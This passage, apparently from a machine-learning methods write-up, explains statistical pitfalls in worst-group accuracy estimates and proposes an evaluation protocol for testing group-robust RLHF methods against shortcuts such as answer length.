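$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Getting the standard error down to one point takes 1,600 examples.

Taking the minimum over groups adds a bias, because the lowest score tends to come from a group with bad luck. If every group has a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test examples, the expected worst-group accuracy is:

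| Number of groups | Expected reported minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 69% |

This bias can hide a real improvement. Suppose ERM has nine groups at 90% and one at 70%, and a robust method brings all ten to 80%. The true worst-group gain is ten points, but with 50 test examples per group, the lowest measured group score will average about 70% for ERM and about 71% for the robust method. One remedy is to use half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its performance.

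Selecting the setting with the best validation score makes the estimate too high instead. If 20 settings are equally good and their validation errors are independent, each with a standard error of 5.7 points, the best score will be about 11 points too high on average. A developer therefore needs fresh data for the final test. Results also vary between training runs. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three seeds, and adding test images would not remove that variation.

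### A protocol for a robust RLHF claim

To test whether a group-robust or invariance method makes an assistant's behavior generalize better, researchers should train at least four kinds of policy: one with the ordinary method, one with the ordinary method on balanced data, one with the robust method, and one with the robust method and random groups. The steps below are based partly on published practice and partly on inference from the failures described above.

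| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name the suspected shortcut, and confirm that it misleads in the test | Salaudeen and colleagues for classifiers; inferred for RLHF |
| Give every method the same tuning budget | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz; Yang and colleagues |
| Include a balanced-data baseline | Idrissi and colleagues for classifiers; inferred for RLHF |
| Include a random-group control | Inferred |
| Use one shift for selection and others for the final test | Inferred, partly from Yu and colleagues |
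| Repeat the final runs with several seeds | Yang and colleagues |
| Score the finished policy's own answers with independent evaluators | *EnGRICH*; Malik and colleagues |
| Report average and worst-group results, with group sizes and intervals | Yang and colleagues for the two results; sizes and intervals inferred |

The equal budget has to cover each method's own settings. Zheng and colleagues compared the best of several penalty weights with a baseline that used a single KL coefficient. For the random-group control, the developer shuffles the group assignments but keeps the group sizes and everything else the same. If the shuffled version gains as much as the real one, the gain didn't come from the information in the groups.

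Using separate shifts for model selection and final testing matters because a developer can overfit to a shift as well as to a dataset. If the suspected shortcut is length, selection could use comparisons from a new website where shorter answers are often better, and the final test could use agentic tasks that reward brief reports. Holding out whole sources gives a more realistic estimate of generalization than holding out individual examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier for malicious prompts ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one 0.3% of the time on ordinary held-out data, but 8.8% of the time on datasets held out entirely. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models for images and text on data sources other than the one each was trained on. Shortcuts that used only the text worked well on the training source but poorly on the others.

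Average results belong in the report because improving results on the worst group can worsen them on other groups. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, fine-tuning two vision-language models on more examples with spurious correlations raised accuracy on unseen correlations of the same general kind but lowered it on ordinary images. For an assistant, the average should include harmless requests.

The protocol takes 84 training runs, because each of the four kinds of policy needs 16 runs to compare settings and five final runs. A developer could do most of them on a small model, though the best settings may differ for a larger one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% on one group, the test needs about 900 prompts from that group for each policy, before allowing for differences between seeds.
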